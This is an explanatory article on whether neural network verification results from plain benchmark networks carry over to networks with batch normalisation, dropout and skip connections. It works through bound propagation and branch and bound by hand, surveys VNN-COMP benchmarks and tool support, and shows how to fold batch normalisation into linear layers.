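# Do neural network verification results on simple benchmark networks carry over to networks with batch normalisation, dropout and skip connections?

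## What a verifier proves and which results could carry over

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. Testing runs the network on a finite sample of inputs, so a network can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. A verifier is a program that searches for either a proof covering the whole set or an input on which the network fails. Researchers compare verifiers on shared collections of problems, especially at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020.

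Much of the evidence about how well verifiers work comes from plain networks, meaning feed-forward networks trained without batch normalisation, dropout or skip connections. Networks in everyday use often have one or more of these components. An engineer who wants to deploy such a network has to judge how far a published result for a plain network applies to it. That depends on the type of result, and so on what a verifier computes.

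### The robustness property

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A property of a classifier has two parts, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) calls the precondition and the postcondition. The precondition defines a set of inputs, and the postcondition is what must be true of their outputs. Both are stated without reference to the network's inner workings. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but violates the postcondition.

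The property that researchers study most is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the prediction alone. For a reference input $a$ with correct class $c$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, it reads:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x-a\|_\infty \le \varepsilon:\quad f_c(x) \ge f_j(x)\ \text{ for every class } j.$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the score of class $j$, and the condition on the left means that no coordinate of $x$ differs from the same coordinate of $a$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The allowed inputs therefore fill a box around $a$. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a property, a network and a time limit.

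Most of the networks in this literature are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, which gives every neuron a value $z$, and then applies the rectified linear unit, $\max(0,z)$. The resulting network is piecewise linear, meaning that the box divides into regions and the network is a linear function on each one. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) explains that linear programming could solve the verification problem if there were no ReLUs. With ReLUs, the problem is NP-hard, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

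### One network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. The reference input is $(0,0)$ and the radius is 1, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range from −1 to 1. The hidden neurons compute

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2 + 2.5, \qquad h_i = \max(0, z_i).$$

Class A's score is $h_2$ and class B's is $h_1$. At the reference input, $h_2 = 2.5$ and $h_1 = 0$, so the network predicts A. Robustness requires the margin $m = h_2 - h_1$ to stay at or above zero over the whole square.

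Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the check that needs the least computation. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and calculates them layer by layer. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) gives the rule, which applies the weights to the midpoint of each interval and the absolute values of the weights to the half-width. For $z_1$ the midpoint is 0 and the half-width is 2, which gives the interval [−2, 2]. For $z_2$ they are 2.5 and 2, which gives [0.5, 4.5]. Applying ReLU to the endpoints puts $h_1$ in [0, 2] and $h_2$ in [0.5, 4.5]. The lowest margin within these bounds is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the proof attempt fails.

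The bound is too pessimistic because it combines two values that cannot occur together. The score $h_2$ drops to 0.5 only at the corner (−1, 1), where $h_1$ is 0, and $h_1$ reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where $h_2$ is 2.5. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same inputs. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) gives an extreme example in which two hidden units always cancel, so the output is exactly zero, yet interval arithmetic still gives it a range of possible values. In deeper networks, each layer starts from the loose bounds of the previous one, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes how the excess grows from layer to layer.

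A better bound treats the two neurons differently. Since $z_2$ is positive everywhere on the square, its ReLU leaves it unchanged, and $h_2 = z_2$. The range of $z_1$ includes both negative and positive values, so its neuron is unstable. According to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), a verifier has to replace the exact function for an unstable neuron with a linear relaxation, which bounds it from above and below with straight lines.

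On a graph with $z_1$ along the bottom and $h_1$ up the side, the ReLU is flat from (−2, 0) to the origin and then rises to (2, 2). The upper line of the relaxation joins the two ends, so $h_1 \le z_1/2 + 1$. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1, and *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) notes that a verifier can tune that slope to tighten the final result. The upper line and the two extreme lower lines enclose a triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2), which is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU over this range.

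The margin subtracts $h_1$, so only the upper line matters here:

$$m \ \ge\ (x_1 - x_2 + 2.5) - \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1\right) = 0.5x_1 - 1.5x_2 + 1.5.$$

The right-hand side is lowest at (−1, 1), where it equals −0.5. Keeping the dependence on the inputs has removed two thirds of the shortfall, but the bound is still negative. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that optimising over a ReLU relaxation gives better bounds than interval analysis but takes more computation.

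The remaining step is to split the problem on the sign of $z_1$. If $z_1 \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and the margin is $x_1 - x_2 + 2.5$, which is at least 0.5. If $z_1 \ge 0$, then $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and the margin is $2.5 - 2x_2$, which is also at least 0.5. The two cases cover the square, so the network is robust there.

This method, called branch and bound, splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, discards those with a safe bound and splits the rest again. Bunel and colleagues showed that several verifiers with different origins were special cases of it. The method can produce too many cases. Splitting one unstable neuron gives two, but splitting twenty can give more than a million if the bounds never become good enough to discard any early.

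### "Not proved" and "false"

The interval calculation failed to prove a property that is true. Any incomplete verifier can fail this way, because it computes bounds and stops. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) explains that such methods are faster and scale better, but sometimes fail to certify a network that is robust. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem until it has a proof or a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a statement from the developers of PyRAT, one of the competing tools, that on ReLU networks it will always answer true or false "given enough time". In practice, a complete verifier often reaches its time limit without an answer. Neither a timeout nor an inconclusive bound shows that a property is false,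 because that requires a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. Both complete and incomplete verifiers can be sound.

A verifier can fail to prove many properties that hold. The ACAS Xu benchmark in the 2026 competition has 186 instances on 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, and the property holds in 139 of them. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139, so treating its failure to prove a property as evidence of an unsafe network would have been wrong in the other 85 cases. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, adds branch and bound to the same family of bounds and proved all 139. Splitting may not account for the whole difference, because SuperSimple ran on ordinary processors and α,β-CROWN ran with a graphics card.

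### Batch normalisation, dropout and skip connections

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network during training. For each neuron or channel, the layer subtracts the mean over the current batch of training examples, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. People use it because it makes training faster and more stable, allowing larger learning steps and reducing the effect of the starting weights. After training, in evaluation mode, the layer uses stored statistics instead of the batch's own, so it becomes a fixed linear operation that engineers can usually fold into a neighbouring layer.

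Dropout sets a random selection of neuron outputs to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. This is meant to reduce overfitting, where a network performs better on its training examples than on new ones. Because any output may be zeroed, each neuron has to learn something useful without depending on particular other neurons. In evaluation mode dropout is off, so every neuron is used.

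A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so the block computes $x + F(x)$ instead of $F(x)$. The layers only have to learn a correction to their input, and the training signal has a short route back to the early layers. This made it practical to train networks with dozens or hundreds of layers. Networks built this way are called residual networks, or ResNets. Unlike dropout, the skip connection remains in the network after training.

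Batch normalisation, dropout and skip connections do not change the robustness formula that a verifier checks. Bunel and colleagues observe that batch normalisation and dropout keep a network piecewise linear at test time, and the formulation that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use allows connections that skip layers. However, all three can affect the weights that training produces, and skip connections can also change the paths along which a verifier has to compute its bounds.

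### Five things a reader might hope to carry over

Published verification results contain five kinds of claim: a proof about one network, a solve rate or running time, a ranking of verifiers, a ranking of training methods, and an explanation of what makes instances hard.

A proof never carries over to a network that computes a different function. The calculation above used particular weights, and its conclusion applies only to them. Suppose retraining changed the constant in $z_2$ from 2.5 to 1.9. The new network has the same architecture and still predicts A at the reference input. But at (1, 1) class A now scores 1.9 and class B scores 2, so the property is false. Another retrained network might well be robust, but it would need its own proof. The original margin is never below 0.5, so a second network whose scores stay within 0.25 of the first network's everywhere on the square would also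 be robust. But proving that the scores stay that close would require verifying the second network.

If two networks compute the same function on the input set in exact arithmetic, a proof for one holds for the other, even if their internal structures differ. Ladner and colleagues warn that many verification algorithms assume real numbers while a running network uses finite precision, and that borderline cases can give different results.

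The other four claims summarise the results of running programs on a sample of instances. Whether they also hold for another network is an empirical question, because no theorem guarantees it or rules it out.

A verifier's solve rate depends strongly on which problems are chosen. For one 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and about 5% timed out. He then picked 60 of these problems for the competition, deliberately including many slow ones, with an average limit of six minutes. The same verifier solved 63% of them, although the networks had not changed. Counterexamples also count as solved. On a benchmark from the team behind the verifier CORA, α,β-CROWN solved 152 of 180 problems, but 127 of those answers were counterexamples, so the high solve rate mostly reflects networks that are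 not robust.

Verifier rankings can reverse between benchmarks even when the components in question don't change. In 2026, SuperSimple solved 99.3% of a malware-classification benchmark and PyRAT solved 97.3%. On ACAS Xu, PyRAT solved every instance and SuperSimple solved 49.5%. The organisers' overview lists no batch normalisation, dropout or skip connections for either benchmark. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found the same pattern more widely. The best verifiers "strongly complement rather than consistently dominate" one another, each solving instances that others miss. Rankings also depend on the scoring rule. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so NeuralSAT scored zero on a sentence-classification benchmark where it had solved 89% of the instances.

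Rankings of training methods usually concern certified training, which minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss to make robustness easier to prove. The CORA team's benchmark, for example, uses one architecture and three datasets, with each network trained in an ordinary way, with IBP or with a related set-based method. The usual measure is verified error, the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies or that the verifier cannot prove robust, so it depends on both the network and the verifier. Among Kaulen's classifiers for the CIFAR-10 image dataset, at the smaller of two radii, widening the network raised verified error from 34.0% to 39.7%. It also raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%, which is enough to account for the whole increase in verified error, so the wider network may be no less robust but harder to verify. The same ambiguity can affect any comparison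 of training methods. A ranking also may not hold for networks with different components, because the bound that certified training minimises is computed through every layer, and a new kind of layer or connection therefore changes the training objective.

Explanations of why an instance is hard to verify seem most likely to carry over, because researchers can look for the same mechanism in another network. The strongest evidence for one such explanation, that unstable neurons make verification harder, comes from Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen. It rewrites the network in an existing instance so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. In the worked example, $h_2$ equals $2 + \max(0, z_2 - 2) - \max(0, 2 - z_2)$ on the square, so two unstable neurons can replace one stable neuron without changing any output there. The original proof of robustness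 still applies, but a verifier now has to handle three unstable neurons instead of one. In the competition, the rewritten instances had three times the time limit of the originals.

Because Li and Nguyen's rewriting keeps the function fixed, the extra difficulty can only come from how the network represents it. Instability is therefore a cause of hardness, at least for the fully connected and convolutional networks they rewrote. Unstable neurons are easy to count in a residual network, but we would need a separate measurement to know whether the count also predicts running time there.

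## Why verification benchmarks use simple networks

The networks that Li and Nguyen rewrote came from four older benchmarks, and all were standard feed-forward networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. Verification researchers have relied on networks like these since the first verification tools appeared, partly because of the computation that proofs require, but largely because of software, file formats and competition rules. If researchers left skip connections out of a benchmark because some tools did not support them, their absence is not evidence that skip connections make proofs harder.

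### The cost of exact proof

The competition benchmark SAT ReLU uses very small networks to show why exact verification is NP-hard. Its author, Edoardo Manino, builds the networks from random 3-SAT formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the problem is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Ladner and colleagues describe each network as having one hidden layer, with one neuron for each clause and two for each variable.

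One construction that fits this description lets 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron for the clause above computes

$$\max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3),$$

which is 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 if any of them is true. Subtracting every clause neuron from 1 gives a first output that reaches 1 only when all the clauses hold. The inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so two more neurons per variable compute $\max(0,x) - \max(0,2x-1)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The sum of these terms is the second output. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is then a solution to the formula.

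A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known method does. The largest formulas have 100 variables and so $2^{100}$ possible assignments, yet the network needs at most 700 hidden neurons. Verification can be hard even without batch normalisation, dropout or skip connections.

The worst case need not be typical, but early experience also gave researchers a reason to start with small networks. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 neurons each, in six layers, yet verification originally took from seconds to days, and some instances never finished.

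The amount of computation verification needs is a reason to use small networks, but a small network can still have skip connections. The preference for plain networks has more to do with the verification tools.

### Tools that accept few kinds of layer

A verifier needs a rule for carrying bounds through each operation in a network, and someone has to write each rule and show that it is sound. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, counted the operations that verifiers of the time could read from a common file format. ERAN, a group of four related verifiers, supported 22, nnenum supported 15, and Marabou and VeriNet supported 12 each. Neurify accepted only networks made of convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, all with ReLU. Many verifiers did not support batch normalisation.

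Some later tools had similar limits. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes an entrant, NeVer2, that supported only feed-forward networks with ReLU layers. NeVer2 took part in four of that year's 20 benchmarks.

Benchmark authors sometimes reshape their networks to suit verification tools. James Ferlez's TLL Verify Bench uses two-level lattice networks, which have several parallel computation paths. Because many tools accept only fully connected networks, Ferlez stacked the paths into a single fully connected network whose weight matrices contain many zeros.

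Missing layer support is no longer much of an obstacle for the strongest tools. α,β-CROWN handles convolutional, residual, recurrent and transformer networks, and nnenum gained some support for residual connections in 2026. A tool's stated support is only a rough guide. Bright was a new entrant in 2026, and its developers describe it as supporting fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, but they also entered it on two benchmarks made of residual networks.

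Teams whose tools have narrow support can still affect which benchmarks count towards the main ranking, because the participating teams vote on them. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams choose it. Any other benchmark with at least one vote goes into a separately scored extended track.

### From incompatible files to shared standards

Before the competition adopted standard formats in 2021, a verifier often could not run on another team's benchmark even if it supported the network's layers. Shriver and colleagues give ACAS Xu as an example. Its networks came in the file format of Reluplex, an early verifier, and its properties were written into Reluplex's code. Other teams had to convert the benchmark before using it. The DAVE benchmark existed only in Neurify's format, and no other verifier had used it.

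DNNV is a program that does this conversion. It reads a network in ONNX, an open format that stores a network as a graph of standard operations, and a property written in DNNV's own language. It then simplifies the network, rewrites the property in a form that the chosen verifier accepts, translates both and runs the verifier. One simplification folds batch normalisation into the preceding layer. If the verifier cannot express a property, DNNV can append two small layers that signal a violation, so the verifier only has to compare two scores.

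Shriver and colleagues tried 13 verifiers on 19 published benchmarks, a total of 247 pairs. They excluded 24 pairs because the verifier could not handle the network's activation functions. They counted a pair as working if the verifier could run, whether or not it proved anything. Of the remaining 223 pairs, 68 (30%) worked without DNNV and 166 (74%) worked with it. DNNV's conversion and simplification removed the obstacle for 98 of the 155 pairs that had not worked, so the proof problem itself was not the obstacle in those cases.

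Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, report using the ONNX format for networks and the VNN-LIB format for properties, so every entrant could now use the same files. However, a shared format does not give a verifier new bounding rules, and a tool that reads ONNX may still reject a file containing an operation it does not support.

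The first version of VNN-LIB also limited which properties researchers could specify. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that it assumed one network with one input and one output, and had no formal grammar, so different tools implemented incompatible variants. To state a property about two networks, or about two runs of the same network, researchers had to merge the models into one file, so the file they verified differed from the ones that would run in deployment.

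Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025. It allows several networks in one problem, several inputs and outputs per network, and constraints on hidden layers. In the 2026 competition, every regular benchmark had a version in the new format, and four extended benchmarks were available only in that format. Tools that did not support a construct used the old version where one existed.

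### Reuse and time limits

Developers usually want to show that a new verifier improves on published results, so they need to test it on the same networks. Shriver and colleagues list five papers that used ACAS Xu, but only one paper for each of 15 of their 19 benchmarks. The competition also reuses benchmarks, and all 25 that were scored in 2025 returned in 2026. Reuse lets researchers measure progress from year to year, but it also preserves old compromises. For example, the lattice networks are still flattened, although the leading tools can now handle parallel paths.

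Competition rules also favour networks that can be verified quickly. The time limits for all instances in a benchmark may total at most six hours, which allows six instances of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes. A benchmark with many instances therefore needs networks that a verifier can handle in minutes. ACAS Xu, for example, has 186 instances, so the limit for each is 116 seconds. The CIFAR-100 image benchmark had four networks in 2022 but later included only the two medium-sized ones.

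The cap has exceptions. Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks in 2026 with total limits of 11.5 and 15 hours. Large networks can also fit under the cap. VGGNet16, the largest in the 2025 list, has 138 million parameters, and its benchmark fits within six hours because it has only 18 instances.

### What the competition benchmarks contain

Kaulen and colleagues label each of the 25 scored benchmarks from 2025 with the kinds of layer in its networks. Grouped by the three components, the labels look like this:

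| Labels | Benchmarks | Total | In regular track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation and residual connections | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT | 3 | 2 |
| Batch normalisation only | Traffic Signs Recognition | 1 | 0 |
| Residual connections only | LinearizeNN, Collins Aerospace, CCTSDB, YOLO, cersyve | 5 | 2 |
| Dropout only | Collins RUL CNN | 1 | 1 |
| None of the three | ACAS Xu, cGAN, CORA, Dist Shift, LSNC-ReLU, MalBeWare, MetaRoom, ml4acopf, NN4Sys, ReluSplitter, safeNLP, SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL Verify Bench, VGGNet16 | 15 | 11 |

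Batch normalisation appears in four benchmarks, residual connections in eight and dropout in one. Of the nine with batch normalisation or residual connections, four were in the regular track, compared with 12 of the other 16. The numbers are small, and several of the nine have other features that tools may not support, so these two components may not explain the difference. In 2026, seven of the nine were in the regular track.

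A benchmark can be labelled residual even if its networks were not trained with skip connections. LinearizeNN tests whether an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear function of its inputs. The old VNN-LIB format could not express that comparison, so the authors added a skip connection that copies the inputs to the output. This connection played no part in training. The cersyve networks combine a safety certificate with a control policy and a model of the system's dynamics, so their residual label may also come from assembling these parts.

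The dropout label is even less informative. Collins RUL CNN, which predicts how long a machine component will last, has the label, but according to the benchmark's description, its networks contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU. Dropout was presumably part of the training and is inactive in the networks that verifiers receive. The original VGG-16 was also trained with dropout, but VGGNet16 has no such label. One dropout label in 25 is therefore a poor estimate of how many networks were trained with dropout.

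Other entries also suggest that the overview is approximate. It lists YOLO's input dimension as 1 to 308, the same as NN4Sys's, but the benchmark's description specifies an image with 8,112 values. It also doesn't label cGAN as residual, although some cGAN networks are vision transformers, which normally have skip connections.

The 2026 competition scored 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the regular track. Ladner and colleagues repeat the component labels for the 25 old benchmarks but give none for the five new ones. They report that SoundnessBench now includes a residual network, which brings the number of benchmarks with residual networks to at least nine. Kaulen's new benchmark of certified classifiers uses convolutional networks, and its description does not mention batch normalisation. The other four new benchmarks have no description, although the names of two suggest that they use ACAS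 Xu networks. The number of benchmarks known to use batch normalisation therefore remains at least four.

Counting benchmarks also obscures how few networks are known to use batch normalisation. The 2026 benchmarks contain 553 networks, of which only seven are labelled or described as using it. Two of these are vision transformers and two are traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights. The other three are convolutional ResNets, two for CIFAR-100 and one for TinyImageNet, and are the closest match to the residual networks commonly used for images.

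These three come from the team behind α,β-CROWN. The team trained the CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN, the linear bounding method at the core of its verifier. It then removed the images for which basic CROWN could already prove robustness, and filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way. A solve rate on these benchmarks therefore describes the harder instances from networks trained with a verifier's bounds. An engineer with an ordinarily trained ResNet has a different kind of network and a different selection of problems.

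### Simplifying realistic models

Several benchmarks are named after a well-known architecture but use a much smaller version of it. The ViT benchmark contains two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them using an operation called attention. The α,β-CROWN team, which also created this benchmark, cut the networks to two and three layers and reduced the number of attention heads. The networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

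The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which made the networks simpler to verify. Layer normalisation calculates a mean and standard deviation from each input as the network runs, so a verifier has to bound a division by a quantity that changes with the input. Batch normalisation in evaluation mode avoids this. Results on this benchmark therefore do not cover transformers that keep layer normalisation.

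For the object detector YOLO, the same team replaced the main body of the YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one. The property is also modest, since it only requires that at least one bounding box still identify the same object after the image changes.

The NN4Sys benchmark has the most detailed record of such changes. In *NN4SysBench*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) collected networks that replace parts of computer systems, such as database indexes and video-streaming controllers. They made a "vanilla" version that keeps the original designs and a "compatible" version for current verifiers. The original database index is a hierarchy of networks in which one network's output determines which runs next. Verifiers could not handle that choice, so the team trained a single network to replace the hierarchy.

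The team also merged networks to express properties. For example, a database's estimate of how many rows a query will return should not fall when the query becomes broader. To check this, the team combined two copies of the estimating network into one network that outputs the difference between their estimates. Even after these changes, some compatible networks contained operations that neither verifier in the study supported.

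Lin and colleagues describe the compatible networks as about as hard to verify as the originals, but this is still an assumption because they timed only the compatible versions. They also note that they retrained the networks, and warn that a violation in the benchmark does not mean the original system is unsafe. A proof about the benchmark network would not carry over to the original either.

Adapting a model to a format can also make it more complicated. In the ml4acopf benchmark, a network predicts settings for an electrical grid. The VNN-LIB format could not express the trigonometric functions in the grid's constraints, so the authors built the constraint calculations into the network. This added sine and cosine operations that the predictor does not need.

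### The case for simple benchmarks

Besides their practical advantages, simple networks make it easier to tell what caused a change in the solve rate. All nine networks in the CORA team's benchmark share one architecture, so differences between them must come from the dataset or the training. If some of the networks also had skip connections, the differences could come from the architecture too.

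Simple networks also help researchers find bugs in verifiers. On a difficult instance, nobody may know the right answer, so a false proof can go unnoticed. For SAT ReLU, Manino generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without one, so the correct answer to every instance is known in advance. SoundnessBench includes instances with hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and a verifier that reports a proof on one of these is wrong. It uses common operations that most verifiers support, so more tools can be tested on it.

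A benchmark with only simple layers, such as ReLU, cannot reveal faults in a verifier's code for other layers. Brix and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team found a soundness fault of this kind in the 2024 competition version of Marabou on the ViT benchmark. Marabou had passed the verification problem, including the transformer's softmax and multiplication operations, to the optimisation program Gurobi, which could then report that no counterexample existed where researchers expected one.

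Li and Nguyen complain that many existing benchmarks are too easy or too hard for modern verifiers and "lack architectural diversity". The competition's organisers emphasise growth. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) describes networks and properties that became larger and more complex every year, and Kaulen and colleagues saw a significant increase in diversity in 2025. Both views fit the record, since the competition has added transformers, object detectors and power-grid models but still has only three networks that clearly resemble a standard image ResNet with batch normalisation. ReluSplitter adds no new kinds of architecture, so it does not fill that gap.

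## Removing dropout and batch normalisation before verification

Few verification benchmarks contain batch normalisation or dropout, but neither layer adds a new kind of nonlinearity for a verifier to bound. An engineer can usually remove both from a network in evaluation mode without changing the function it computes in exact arithmetic, although the trained weights still reflect their use during training.

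### Dropout in evaluation mode

During training at dropout rate $p$, an output $h$ becomes $h/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$ and zero otherwise, so its average stays at $h$. The engineer can therefore delete the layer after training without any correction. Some older implementations leave the outputs unscaled during training and multiply them by $1-p$ afterwards. In that case, the engineer can multiply the next layer's weights by $1-p$ instead.

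Collins RUL CNN, the only competition benchmark with a dropout label, has 62 instances on three convolutional networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that six of the seven tools solved all of them in 2025, proving 39 and finding counterexamples for the other 23. The seventh tool, SobolBox, solved 34, but dropout cannot explain the gap because SobolBox samples the network's outputs and ignores its layers. Dropout was therefore no obstacle at inference. These results do not show that training with dropout makes networks easy to verify, because these networks have at most 262,000 parameters and the robustness properties change only 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs.

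### Folding batch normalisation into a linear layer

In the networks that Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella (2020), in *NeVer 2.0*, describe, batch normalisation comes after each hidden linear layer and before the ReLU. For one neuron, the two steps are

$$z = w\cdot x + b, \qquad y = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\kappa}} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $v$ are the stored mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\kappa$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All five are fixed after training. Writing $s = \gamma/\sqrt{v+\kappa}$ and substituting the first equation into the second gives

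$$y = (s\,w)\cdot x + \big(s\,(b-\mu)+\beta\big).$$

This is a linear layer with weights $w' = s\,w$ and bias $b' = s\,(b-\mu)+\beta$. In a fully connected layer, each neuron has its own $s$, which multiplies that neuron's row of the weight matrix. In a convolutional layer, each output channel has its own $s$, which multiplies that channel's filter.

Suppose a neuron has weight 2 and bias 1, and its batch normalisation has stored mean 3, stored variance 4, scale 1.5 and shift 0.5. If we ignore $\kappa$, $s = 1.5/2 = 0.75$. The folded weight is $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$, and the folded bias is $0.75 \times (1-3) + 0.5 = -1$. For an input of 2, the original layers compute $z = 5$ and then $y = 1.5 \times (5-3)/2 + 0.5 = 2$. The folded layer gives the same result in one step, $1.5 \times 2 - 1 = 2$.

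Folding lets a verifier with no rule for batch normalisation process the network, but it does not tighten the bounds. If the input ranges from 0 to 1, then $z$ lies in [1, 3], and normalising that interval puts $y$ in [−1, 0.5]. The folded layer gives the same interval for $y$.

The same example shows that unstable neurons should be counted from the ReLU's input. The linear layer's output is always positive on this range, but the ReLU receives the normalised value, which can have either sign. The neuron is therefore unstable, and someone who counted from the linear layer's output would miss it.

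A folding program also has to include $\kappa$. With a variance of 4 and a typical $\kappa$ of 0.00001, omitting $\kappa$ changes $s$ by about one part in a million. If the stored variance is also 0.00001, because the neuron hardly varied during training, omitting $\kappa$ makes $s$ about 41% too large.

Pruning can also use the normalisation layer, but it changes the function the network computes. NeVer 2.0 offers network slimming, which uses the batch normalisation scales to find and remove neurons of low importance. Guidotti and colleagues ran the verifier Marabou on one network for the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. Marabou solved none of the problems before slimming and 18 afterwards, but those 18 proofs apply only to the slimmed network.

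### Layer orders that need care

The derivation assumes that batch normalisation comes directly after a linear layer. If a ReLU comes between them, folding the normalisation into the linear layer gives the wrong answer. With the same numbers and an input of 0, the original linear layer outputs 1, the ReLU leaves it at 1, and the normalisation returns −1. After folding, the linear layer outputs −1 and the ReLU changes it to 0.

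Batch normalisation that follows a ReLU can be folded into the next layer. It computes $s\,h + t$ from the ReLU's output $h$, where $t = \beta - s\mu$. In this example, $s = 0.75$ and $t = -1.75$. If the next layer has weight 4 and bias 1, it computes $4(0.75h - 1.75) + 1 = 3h - 6$, so the folded layer has weight 3 and bias −6. This works only if every layer that uses the normalised value is linear and can absorb the change.

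Folding batch normalisation forwards into a convolution can fail at the edges of an image. Many convolutions pad their input with zeros to keep the output the same size. This padding comes after the normalisation, so it does not include the constant $t$. If $t = -1.75$ and a one-dimensional filter has three weights of 1, the constant contributes $3 \times (-1.75) = -5.25$ in the middle of the input. At either end, one of the three positions is padding, so the constant contributes only $2 \times (-1.75) = -3.5$. A convolution has a single bias per output channel, so it cannot represent both values.

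One remedy is to pad with $-t/s$ (about 2.33 here), the value that normalisation maps to zero. Another is to leave the normalisation as a separate layer. The problem does not arise when normalisation comes after the convolution, because the folded bias is then the same at every position.

Skip connections can prevent folding. If normalisation comes after the addition, it computes $s\,(x + F(x)) + t$. The last layer of $F$ can absorb its own share, but the skip path has no weights to absorb the factor $s$. If a ReLU follows, the normalisation cannot be folded forwards either and has to stay as a separate affine layer, which only multiplies by constants and adds constants. This loses no precision, because a verifier can carry bounds through an affine layer exactly, but the verifier has to support the layer. In the original ResNet design, each normalisation comes directly after a convolution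 and before the addition, so all of them fold.

Folding multiplies each weight by $s$, so it can also turn binary weights, which are each −1 or 1, into ordinary real numbers. A tool designed for binary weights could then no longer handle the layer. Two of the networks in the Traffic Signs Recognition benchmark combine batch normalisation with binary weights. The larger has 1,772,896 binary parameters and 2,368 real ones.

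### Exporting the wrong function

If an engineer exports the network in training mode, batch normalisation uses statistics from the current batch instead of the stored statistics that folding relies on, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

The extreme case is a fully connected layer that processes one input at a time. The mean of a single value is the value itself, so $z - \mu$ is always zero and the neuron in the example outputs its shift, 0.5, for every input. A network made of such layers would give the same output for every input. A verifier would correctly prove that it is robust, but the proof would not apply to the network in use. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, raises an error in this case, but it accepts a single image in a convolutional layer, where it calculates the mean and variance over all positions in the image. The verifier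 then has to handle the same difficult division as with layer normalisation.

If dropout is exported in training mode, the network remains random, so running the exported file twice on the same input gives different outputs. If batch normalisation is exported in training mode, an image gives different outputs when run alone and as part of a batch. Differences the size of rounding errors are normal in both checks.

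Some engineers keep dropout on after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they run the network many times on each input, average the outputs, and treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty. The robustness formula does not define what should hold for a network whose output is random.

The two-neuron network from the worked example in the first section is robust, with a margin of at least 0.5. Suppose it now applies dropout at a rate of one half to its hidden neurons. At the input (1, 1), $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 2.5, and dropout doubles whichever values it keeps. Four outcomes are possible, each with probability one quarter:

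| Neurons kept | Margin of A over B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | A |
| Only $h_2$ | 5 | A |
| Only $h_1$ | −4 | B |
| Neither | 0 | Tie |

The requirement that every outcome favour A fails, although the network is robust in evaluation mode. The requirement that the average margin stay at or above zero holds, because the average here is 0.5. This equals the evaluation-mode margin because the scores are linear in $h_1$ and $h_2$. In a deeper network, ReLUs after the dropout can make the average differ from the evaluation-mode output. Another possible requirement, that A win with at least 90% probability at every input, fails here.

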